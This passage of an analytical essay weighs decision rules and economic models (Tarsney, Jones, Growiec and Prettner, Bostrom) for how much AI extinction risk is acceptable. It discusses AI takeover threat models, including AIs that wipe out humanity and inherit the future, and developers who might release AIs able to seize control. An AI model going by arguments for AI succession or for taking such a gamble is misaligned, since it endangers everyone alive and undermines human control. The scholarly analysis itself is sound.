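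The objection is strong. Saying there is no chance of such a future might well be overconfident, but a person can avoid that mistake without settling on 0.01%. If they choose one in a billion billion instead, the expected number of lives is still 10^34, so almost any guess leads to the same recommendation. As with the devil's last ticket, the prize is so large that the odds hardly matter. Gowers's sum doesn't have this problem, because there is good evidence that eight billion people exist.

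### Background uncertainty

Tarsney argues in the last part of *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that people who reject expected value very often can't ignore these calculations, because their own rules will give the same answer once they account for how little they know about the rest of the world.

The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some. Choosing the dominated option seems hard to justify. People who maximise a bounded utility function never choose it, as long as better outcomes get higher utility, and neither do people who use tail discounting and break ties sensibly.

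Suppose a risky rescue has a 50% chance of killing one person, some probability p of saving two, and otherwise no effect. The rescue saves more lives in expectation than doing nothing if p is above 25%. But neither option dominates the other, because doing nothing is certain to kill nobody. A cautious person could reasonably refuse the rescue even if p were 40%.

Now suppose this person cares about the total value of the world, including lives that the rescue can't affect. They don't know how many people and animals have ever lived, or how happy they were, so they are very uncertain about the total. For any target total, a successful rescue lifts the world to the target if the rest of the world falls short by up to two lives. A rescue that kills someone drops the world below the target if the rest of the world reaches it with less than one life to spare. When the uncertainty is wide, the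 rest of the world is about twice as likely to be in the two-life range as in the one-life range. So the chance that the rescue lifts the world to the target is proportional to 2 × p, and the chance that it drops the world below the target is proportional to 1 × 0.5. If p is slightly above 25%, the rescue improves the chance of reaching every possible target.

The uncertainty doesn't have to be very large. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) gives an example in which the person is 95% confident that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range of 1,000 lives. The rescue then dominates doing nothing once p exceeds about 25.2%. This leaves almost no room for caution, even though the person never agreed to maximise expected value.

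This doesn't work for extremely long odds. Suppose a person can either save one life for certain or take a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any target total by more than its own probability of success. The sure life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls just short of the target. If the middle half of the person's estimates for the rest of the world covers a range of 10^14 lives, the chance of falling just short is roughly 1 in 10^14 for targets in the middle of the range. So however large the prize, the long shot can dominate only if its chance of success is better than about 1 in 10^14.

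A person with $3,500 to give could save one life through vitamin A supplements or spend the money on preventing extinction. Based on the figures for engineered diseases, the second option lowers the risk of extinction by 1.4 in 10^13. If survival has only a 1% chance of leading to a vast future, the relevant probability falls to 1.4 in 10^15, which is too low for dominance. A more optimistic estimate, that $100 billion could reduce the total risk of extinction by one percentage point, gives 3.5 in 10^12 after the same adjustment, which is well above the level needed. Tarsney thinks preventing extinction probably meets the standard for dominance.

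People who reject fanaticism can refuse some demands because the chance of making a difference is so small. For example, there is a tiny chance that any given person is a symptomless carrier of a new disease that could wipe out humanity. With enough future lives at stake, maximising expected value might require everyone to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work.

Past lives were a problem for bounded utility in the ancient Egypt example, but here they help make the rival rules agree with expected value. This applies only to people who judge a choice by the total value of everything that ever happens. Someone who cares instead about the good they do has no reason to count the Egyptians and can remain as cautious as before.

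### A vast future without humans

So far the calculations with large numbers have supported reducing the risk, but similar ones can support taking it. If we count only people alive now, delay can also mean lives lost, since about 0.75% of the population dies each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to save as many people as it lost. That assumption is very optimistic, and if AI prevented fewer deaths, the required reduction in risk would be proportionally smaller.

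Counting future lives can also favour taking the risk because some of those lives might be AIs. Bostrom defined existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and AIs might be a form of such life. A giant asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build a civilisation, but AIs that killed everyone might go on to settle the galaxy. If they were conscious and happy, most of the 10^52 lives in the largest estimates could still exist, though none would be human.

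Some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, conclude that the usual case for delaying AI isn't utilitarian. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to equal wellbeing has no basic reason to prefer human descendants to artificial ones. On this view, people who treat an AI takeover like an asteroid that would wipe out humanity must be relying on a special concern for the human species. Every generation of humans already dies and leaves the world to others, and being replaced by AIs might not be much worse. People who make this argument can still think it would be terrible for everyone alive today to die.

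The cutoff risk depends heavily on how good the future would be if AIs replaced humanity. In the version of the common bet that counts future generations, the status quo was worth 91, success 100 and extinction 0, so the cutoff was 9%. If the AIs' future would be worth 50 after subtracting the loss of everyone alive today, the cutoff doubles to 18%. If it would be worth 90, the cutoff is 90%. At 91 or more, extinction is no worse than the status quo, so no risk is too high.

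One objection is that AIs might have no experiences at all. They may well pursue goals in complicated ways, but it is an open question whether that gives them interests that matter morally, whereas nobody seriously doubts that humans matter. Another objection is that AIs would probably care about different things. Children share their parents' genes and much of their culture, so each generation passes on much of what it values. A defender of the AI successors can answer that people will train these systems on human writing and choose how to train them, so their goals won't be a random draw from all possible goals. That is true, but if an AI kills everyone, its training has failed in at least one very important respect, and it would be surprising if it had still learned to care about wellbeing.

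The defender can also say that we know too little to expect the AIs' future to be better or worse than ours. But not knowing which is better doesn't make the two equal in expected value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI successors would create as much value as humans would, and a 90% chance that they would create none. Their future then has a tenth of the expected value of ours, and the other nine tenths would be lost if they wiped out humanity.

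One thought experiment is meant to show that people care little about the species. In one scenario, everyone alive gets 100 more years in utopia, then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the world. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Most people would probably choose the first, but they would do so for the 100 good years, regardless of who came next. A better test would give the present generation the same lives in both scenarios and change only the successors. Many people would then prefer humans.

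### Whether AI staff would take the gamble

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that this reasoning is already a danger inside AI companies. He writes that many people who work on AI lean towards total utilitarianism, and that utilitarians might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. If AIs could get more pleasure than humans from the same electricity, giving them nearly all the resources would maximise wellbeing. He cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that describes a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99% and humans keep the rest.

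Hendrycks allows that perhaps nobody at the companies would endorse extinction. He worries about a conflict between keeping humans safe and keeping a vast future possible. If the public voted to limit the power of AIs permanently, a utilitarian developer might think this would sacrifice nearly all the value of the future, and so might release AIs that could take control.

Hendrycks relies partly on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, for evidence about what staff believe. Critch thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because they believe AIs would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists ties between effective altruism and senior staff at Anthropic, and says effective altruists have led alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

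This is weak evidence for such a serious charge. Critch's figures are one person's estimates about the whole profession, not about the people who decide what to release. Knowing effective altruists, or being one, doesn't show that someone would gamble with human survival. But staff who would take the gamble might not admit it. One xAI employee posted in favour of AI succession and soon afterwards announced that he had left the company because of his posts.

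In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that effective altruists worry about human extinction "almost obsessively", and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to create a flourishing future. Another argued that even someone who wants a universe of happy AIs needs to solve the alignment problem first, since a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's wellbeing. This seems like the best practical reply because it gives such a person a strong reason to oppose a reckless launch. Its limit, as a third commenter noticed, is that an AI could be very good at making itself happy and still wipe out humanity.

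The first commenter also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality only because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes a theory called Eigenism, under which people should care more about others the more closely they are connected to them. An earlier critique, *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, pointed out that under his own illustrative figures, a person matters 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger. But rejecting the gamble doesn't require Eigenism, because a person can give equal weight to all conscious beings and still believe that a company has no right to risk eight billion people's lives without their consent.

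### What depends on values and what depends on the rule

Suppose a government must choose between keeping humans in control, which guarantees 10^16 good human lives, and handing control to AIs, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing 10^52 happy AI lives and otherwise produces nothing. If the wellbeing of AIs doesn't count, handing over control has no possible benefit, and the government should refuse whether it maximises expected value or follows a more cautious rule.

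If AI lives count as much as human lives, the government's choice depends on its decision rule. It will take the gamble if it maximises expected value and refuse if its utility has a low enough ceiling. Background uncertainty doesn't guarantee that both rules give the same answer, because the sure 10^16 lives are 100 times the range of 10^14 assumed for the rest of the world. The choice of rule matters much less to a donor with $3,500 than to people who can put the whole future at stake in one decision. If the donor cares about total value, most reasonable rules will tend to give the same answer about the donation, and what the donor should do depends mainly on how many future lives they expect and whether those lives count.

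## Jones's model of growth against extinction: bounded utility

Advanced AI might make everyone much richer. Economists usually value such gains by assuming that the more a person already consumes, the less she benefits from consuming more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones used this assumption to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. His answer depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life.

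### How long to run the AI

Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure. A planner chooses how many years, T, to run the AI before shutting it off. Consumption per person grows to e^(0.1T) times its starting level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T). For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors' consumption then stays constant forever. The model sets the utility of death at zero.

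Write u(c) for the utility of a year of life at consumption c, and u′(c) for the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Call the growth rate g and the yearly risk δ (delta). If the planner runs the AI for a little longer, the expected loss is δ × u(c), the chance of extinction times what each year of life is worth. The gain is g × c × u′(c), the extra consumption times the value of each unit. The planner should stop when the two are equal, which means when

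v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the loss and the gain equally.

To find v(c) for the United States today, Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million. This means that people will typically pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, so 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000. So v(c) is about 6 now, while g ÷ δ is 10. The planner should run the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption.

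### A utility function with a ceiling

How rich that is depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, gamma (γ), which says how fast extra consumption loses value. If a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her at a gamma of 1 and a quarter as much at a gamma of 2. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The average American's consumption today is c = 1, and the constant ū is chosen so that v(1) = 6. With a gamma of 2, ū is 7 and utility is 7 − 1/c. Utility is then 6 today, 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times, and no amount of consumption can bring it to 7. Utility also has a ceiling of ū for any other gamma above 1, because the amount subtracted from ū shrinks towards zero as people get richer. With a gamma of 1, known as log utility, there is no ceiling, and every doubling of consumption adds about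 0.7.

With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so it reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's level, roughly the gap between the United States and the poorest countries. Reaching that level takes 40 years of 10% growth, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. With a gamma of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner then shuts the AI off after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction. A gamma of 3 roughly halves the time and the risk.

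If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is less than 6, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the value of gamma. A change of one percentage point in the estimated risk therefore moves someone with log utility from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

The model also implies that poorer people should be more willing to risk extinction. At half the average American's consumption, with a gamma of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. Someone at that level would want to run the AI for more than five years even at a yearly risk of 2%, and would accept about a 10% chance of extinction. But everyone would face the same risk, including people with much less to gain.

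Jones assumes here that the economy doesn't grow without AI, which makes the gamble look better than it should. A forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added 2% growth in the years without AI. In the case where this mattered most, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### Infinite consumption

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when AI is adopted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately.

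Discounting and deaths together reduce the weight of future years by 2% a year. With a gamma of 2, total future utility per person is then 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth, and 350 with infinite consumption. With 10% growth, adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 is more than 325, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises the cutoff only to 7.1%, because people already fairly close to the utility ceiling can't gain much.

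| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. This is another case of fanaticism, and Jones finds it unappealing.

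When gamma is 2 or 3, halving the death rate has a much larger effect than infinite consumption, because the ceiling on utility limits how good each year can be but not how many years people live. At a discount rate of 2% a year, which includes a 1% death rate, the future is worth 50 years of life to the present population. If AI cuts the death rate to 0.5%, that rises to 67 years. This gain of one third justifies a 25% risk of extinction by itself, and the extra consumption accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk.

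Jones also tried a lower discount rate, which gives future generations more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't extend life, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91%. At this lower discount rate, the future is worth about 180 years of life for the present population without AI and 2,000 years with it.

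Much of that jump comes from extra people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean the population grows faster forever. In another of his examples, with a constant number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

The ceiling in this model therefore applies to each person's utility in a given year, not to the total. Enough extra people can still outweigh anything, so Jones's planner remains fanatical about population. But the planner avoids the philosophical problems of timidity, such as making the choice of policy depend on facts about ancient Egypt.

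### Paying to reduce the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the same value of life to estimate how much to spend on making AI safer, assuming that people will build advanced AI. If a statistical life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the danger arrives, that comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

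Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States reduced economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that a rich country can bear costs on this scale.

What people would pay to remove the whole risk is an upper limit on what is worth spending, because money may not remove much of it. In Jones's baseline, extinction has a 1% probability over ten years, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

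Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1%, or nearly $300 billion a year for the United States, in 65% of the simulations, but it was zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and hard to reduce. For example, lowering the initial risk in the baseline from 1% to 0.1% brings the best amount of spending down to zero.

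The weakest assumption is that more spending never makes things worse. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's result, pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If they are right, a government that spent $300 billion a year could speed up dangerous research along with safety research. Jones's arithmetic is a good reason to look for useful ways to spend the money, but it can't show that there are enough of them.

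### Why a similar model accepts much less risk

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reached a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), whose model they first circulated in 2025. They suppose that AI takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth to 30% a year, but may have the wrong goals and kill everyone immediately. With a gamma of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The cutoff is 45% with log utility and about 1 in 87,000 with a gamma of 2.

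Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption at a gamma of 2 was 7.1%, thousands of times higher. Most of the gap comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so people's utility is already almost at its ceiling. At a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption in their model, compared with the 6 that Jones takes from the value of a statistical life. Using Jones's figure and leaving the rest of their model the same raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

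So the 0.28% figure shouldn't count for much in a decision about whether to build AI. Their estimates of how much consumption to give up for safety are more reliable, because they use log utility, which makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year. At 30% growth, consumption rises eightfold in about seven years, which would make up for the loss. Even with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would give up at least 10%.

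### Utility with no floor

When gamma is above 1, utility in Jones's formula has an upper bound but no lower bound. As consumption approaches zero, 7 − 1/c falls without limit. This doesn't affect his results, because extinction counts as zero and consumption never falls, but it matters a great deal if things can go badly wrong while people are still alive.

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He used rough estimates of a 5% chance that the world eventually warms by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Nobody has observed such warming, so we can learn little from data about how bad the worst cases could be. Weitzman showed that this ignorance produces a fat tail, meaning the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its severity increases.

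That is a problem because it can make the expected loss infinite. With a gamma of 2, cutting consumption to a tenth of today's level lowers utility by about 10 units, cutting it to a hundredth lowers it by about 100, and cutting it to a thousandth lowers it by about 1,000. If the probabilities of these disasters are 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the pattern continues without end, each disaster adds about 0.1 to the expected loss. The total is therefore infinite, like the expected prize in the St Petersburg game.

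Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, if consumption has no floor, there is no limit to how much people today should give up to secure one more unit of future consumption. An economist can add a floor, but the answer then depends on where it is set. Weitzman tied the floor to the value of avoiding the end of civilisation. The floor is 1% of today's consumption if that value is 100 times yearly consumption per person, and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. He saw no good way to choose between such numbers.

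The economist William Nordhaus thought this was a reason to reject the utility function. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero and that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Without a floor on utility, we should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He adds that a fat tail isn't enough for the dismal theorem to hold. The probability of disasters must also fall more slowly than their severity rises, and he found no sign of this in the historical record of collapses in consumption. But that record contains no runaway warming or misaligned superintelligence, so we can't use it to determine how fat the tail is for either.

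In a talk at the Markus Academy (2023), Jones compared AI to climate change as another fat-tailed risk. If consumption would stay at today's level without AI and gamma is 2, infinite consumption raises utility in his formula from 6 to 7, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 14%. If the bad outcome is instead an AI that leaves everyone alive on 1% of the average American's consumption, about $400 a year, the formula gives that life a utility of −93, and the planner would accept a risk of only 1%.

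### Whether the ceiling is real

At a gamma of 2, Jones's formula reaches zero, meaning that life is no better than death, at a seventh of the average American's consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less. The formula implies that living on $400 a year is far worse than being dead, but few of the many people who have lived on about that much would say so. The formula is therefore wrong about lives we can observe, which is a reason to be careful about using it for utopia.

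Some evidence supports a gamma above 1. Growiec and Prettner say the range from 0.7 to 2 covers the reasonable estimates, most of which are above 1. Weitzman took his value of 2 from work by Jones and Robert Hall on health spending. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on health, which makes sense if extra years of life keep their value while extra consumption loses it. Jones's reason for setting log utility aside is weaker. He finds it unappealing that infinite consumption would justify almost any risk, but someone who chooses gamma to avoid that conclusion can't then use the model as evidence against it.

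Even perfect data on ordinary incomes couldn't show that utility has a ceiling. Suppose a person's utility follows Jones's formula with a gamma of 2 up to ten times today's consumption, then changes smoothly to log utility. Data on people below that level wouldn't reveal the change. Yet this person's utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certainty. The difference is smaller for large but finite amounts. A million times today's consumption would justify a 25% risk of extinction, compared with 14% with the ceiling. In practice, then, how much room for improvement is left matters more than whether a ceiling exists.

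That is hard to judge from consumption alone. Gamma measures how much people value more of the things that money already buys. A successful AI might also cure depression and chronic pain, or make possible experiences that nobody can buy today. If such changes raised the utility of a year from 6 to 9, they would justify a one-in-three risk without any increase in consumption. Jones's small cutoffs are a good argument against risking extinction to get richer, but they are of little use for judging a utopia that is better in other ways.

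The choice of gamma is also partly a choice about whose preferences count. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few political leaders and chief executives may decide whether to deploy AI, and that their public behaviour suggests unusually low risk aversion. Their gamma might therefore be lower than that of the people their decision affects.

### A tenth of the people or a tenth of a chance

Jones's planner treats a policy that is certain to kill 10% of people as equally bad as one with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and that accounting for this view would lower his cutoffs.

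The strongest reason to agree with Growiec and Prettner is that the survivors of a disaster can have children and rebuild. They suggest this is why people may accept risks to themselves that they wouldn't accept for humanity as a whole. They cite work in evolutionary economics that found natural selection should make us more averse to a risk that strikes everyone together than to an equal risk that strikes people separately.

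As in the common bet, counting future generations lowers the cutoff unless they would gain as much from AI as we would. If the loss of future generations makes extinction three times as bad as Jones assumes, and those generations would gain nothing from AI, the 4.9% cutoff for fast growth falls to 1.7%.

On the other hand, a person who cares only about those alive today might reasonably prefer a 10% chance of extinction to the certain death of 10% of people. The certain deaths would number more than 800 million and leave everyone else grieving, while the extinction risk leaves a 90% chance that nobody dies. Jones's assumption lies between this view and the opposing one.

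### The common bet with a ceiling

In Jones's model with a gamma of 2, a future with 10% growth is worth only about 1.05 times as much as a future without AI. If success in the common bet is worth 1.05 instead of 10, the cutoff risk falls from 90% to about 4.8%, even though the rule still maximises expected utility.

Infinite consumption would make success worth 1.08, and halving the death rate as well would make it worth 1.44. Someone who thinks success is worth 10 must therefore expect AI to bring much more than wealth, such as far longer lives, many more people, or a kind of happiness that money can't buy now.

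## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence: expected years of life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give everyone alive today the most expected years of life. The main benefit in the paper is much longer lives. He deliberately leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation.

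Bostrom compares developing AI to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette, but someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease. The patient may still want to postpone the operation if a better surgeon will be available next year. The decision is therefore both whether to launch superintelligence at all and how long to wait.

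### Forty years against 1,400

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he supposes that medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Write p for the probability of failure. Launching now gives more expected years than never launching if

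(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which means p < 97%. In the common bet, this is like making success worth 35 times as much as the status quo.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400 years would produce about the same average. Bostrom replied that he hadn't called a 97% risk acceptable, only shown that any lower risk raises life expectancy under his assumptions. He added that killing people may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that some people care about unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the reader's scenario, but his calculation includes neither, so anyone who finds them convincing thinks that more than expected years of life matters.

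The cutoff also depends heavily on the assumptions. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Cutoff risk |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% |
| Only 60 years after success | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after success | 72% |
| The same, with a gamma of 0.26 over years of life | 61% |

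Discounting makes a large difference because most of the gain is centuries away. At 3% a year, the 40 years people expect without superintelligence count as 18, and the 1,400 years count as only 33.

### How much extra centuries are worth

The first sum treats 1,400 more years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore adds a gamma like the one in Jones's model, but for years of life instead of consumption. The utility of x years is proportional to x^(1 − γ), so without discounting the cutoff is

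1 − (40 ÷ 1,400)^(1 − γ)

Bostrom uses a gamma of 0.26, from a range of 0.15 to 0.35 based on health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. This value lowers the cutoff only from 97% to 93%. A cutoff of 10% would need a gamma of about 0.97. At a gamma of 1 or more, the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no risk of it would be worth taking.

The surgery comparison can be used to test these numbers, because only the ratio between the two lifespans matters in the formula. Suppose a patient has one year to live and an operation would give her 35, the same ratio as 40 years to 1,400. With a gamma of 0.97, she would refuse the operation if it carried more than a 10% risk of death, which few patients in her position would do. A gamma of 0.26 also has odd implications, since someone with 40 years left would accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double them. Someone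 who would accept at most a 10% risk for that doubling has a gamma of about 0.85, and their cutoff for the 1,400 years is 42%.

So a person could reasonably have a cutoff far below 93%, but it's hard to get the cutoff down to 10% just by making later years count for less. People who would refuse a 10% risk of extinction in return for 1,400 years probably care about something besides their own lifespan.

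### Waiting while the risk falls

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. If safety research makes a later launch less dangerous, waiting may be better than either, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the expected years of life gained from lower AI risk exceed those lost to these deaths.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, which brings it to 16.4% after one year. Bostrom converts 40 years of remaining life into a death rate of 2.5% a year. To keep the example simple, ignore the value of life before the launch and ask only how likely a person is to be alive after a successful one. If the launch comes after t years, that probability is

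e^(−0.025t) × (1 − 0.2 × e^(−0.2t))

The first part is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. At the start, the risk of failure is falling by 4 percentage points a year. Ordinary deaths lower the combined chance by 2.5% of the 80% chance of success, or 2 points a year, so waiting is better. After about three years, the risk is down to 11% and falling by only 2.2 points a year. Ordinary deaths then also lower the combined chance by 2.2 points a year, so this is the best time to launch.

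More generally, the planner in this example should launch when the risk reaches m ÷ (m + r), where m is the death rate and r is the rate at which the risk falls. The starting risk affects how long that takes, but neither it nor the size of the prize affects the risk at which to launch. Even a fanatic should wait while waiting improves the odds, because a later launch offers a better chance of the same prize.

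Pessimism about safety research favours launching sooner, because waiting would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom's full formula also counts the years of life before launch. If safety work removes half of the risk each year, launching at once is best only when the risk is below about 3%. The threshold rises to 19% if safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, and to 69% if it removes 1%. Very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because the work is soon done, so the longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress.

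Bostrom's model overstates the harm of short delays because it uses a constant death rate of 2.5%, a simplification that treats a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old as equally likely to die next year. Only about 0.75% of the population dies each year, because most people alive now will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.75%, the planner in the example should wait about eight and a half years instead of three, and launch when the risk is below 4%.

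### Discounting, quality of life and age

The next table gives Bostrom's best waiting times when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
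| With life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With a gamma of 0.26 | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait here because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while leaving the weight given to dying soon nearly unchanged. A better life after launch shortens the wait, since each year of delay is a year of worse life. If the improvement is large enough, discounting shortens the wait too, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. With all these assumptions together, the planner still launches at a risk of 18% to 21% in the three cases where waiting is best.

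These are averages, and people of different ages would want different dates. In the simple example, someone with ten years left has a death rate of 10% a year and would want to launch immediately at any risk below 33%. Someone with 60 years left would rather wait almost five years, until the risk is below 8%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner.

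The opposite follows if a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. The young would then lose the most from a failed launch, and the old would gain little from a successful one. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value another year, but weak evidence of how much they would value another thousand.

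### A burst of safety progress

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with their work. He supposes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and 25% a year for the following year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year after that. The risk falls by almost half over the first two stages.

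If such a system existed today and the slower of those two rates applied, the best pause would be 1.3 years for an initial risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Bostrom's second and third stages end at exactly those points, so the pause lengths mostly reflect a schedule he made up. The general case for pausing late is still reasonable.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause before full deployment. In one scenario, the system would normally arrive in ten years and the initial risk is 20%. A planner who could speed up development would get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

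Hurrying is the riskier part of this advice, because it helps only if the burst of progress comes and developers actually pause. Bostrom notes that a leading company can pause alone only until a competitor catches up, and that current leads are a matter of months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into military projects or less cooperative countries, or could become permanent.

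If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer pause would be justified. If the death rate fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system was ready, the best pause for an initial risk of 80% would rise from 6.3 years to 18. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, which is a serious gap because the case for hurrying depends on people having no other way to live much longer.

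### Testing before launch

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the planner doesn't know the risk at the start. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails 80% of the time.

A version with only those two possibilities shows how the tests help. If both are equally likely, the average risk is 42.5%. After one pass, the dangerous kind of system becomes much less likely and the average falls to 18%. After a second pass, it falls to 8%. If the system fails the first test instead, the average rises to 76%. The best plan is therefore to launch if the system keeps passing and keep working if it fails, rather than to fix a date in advance.

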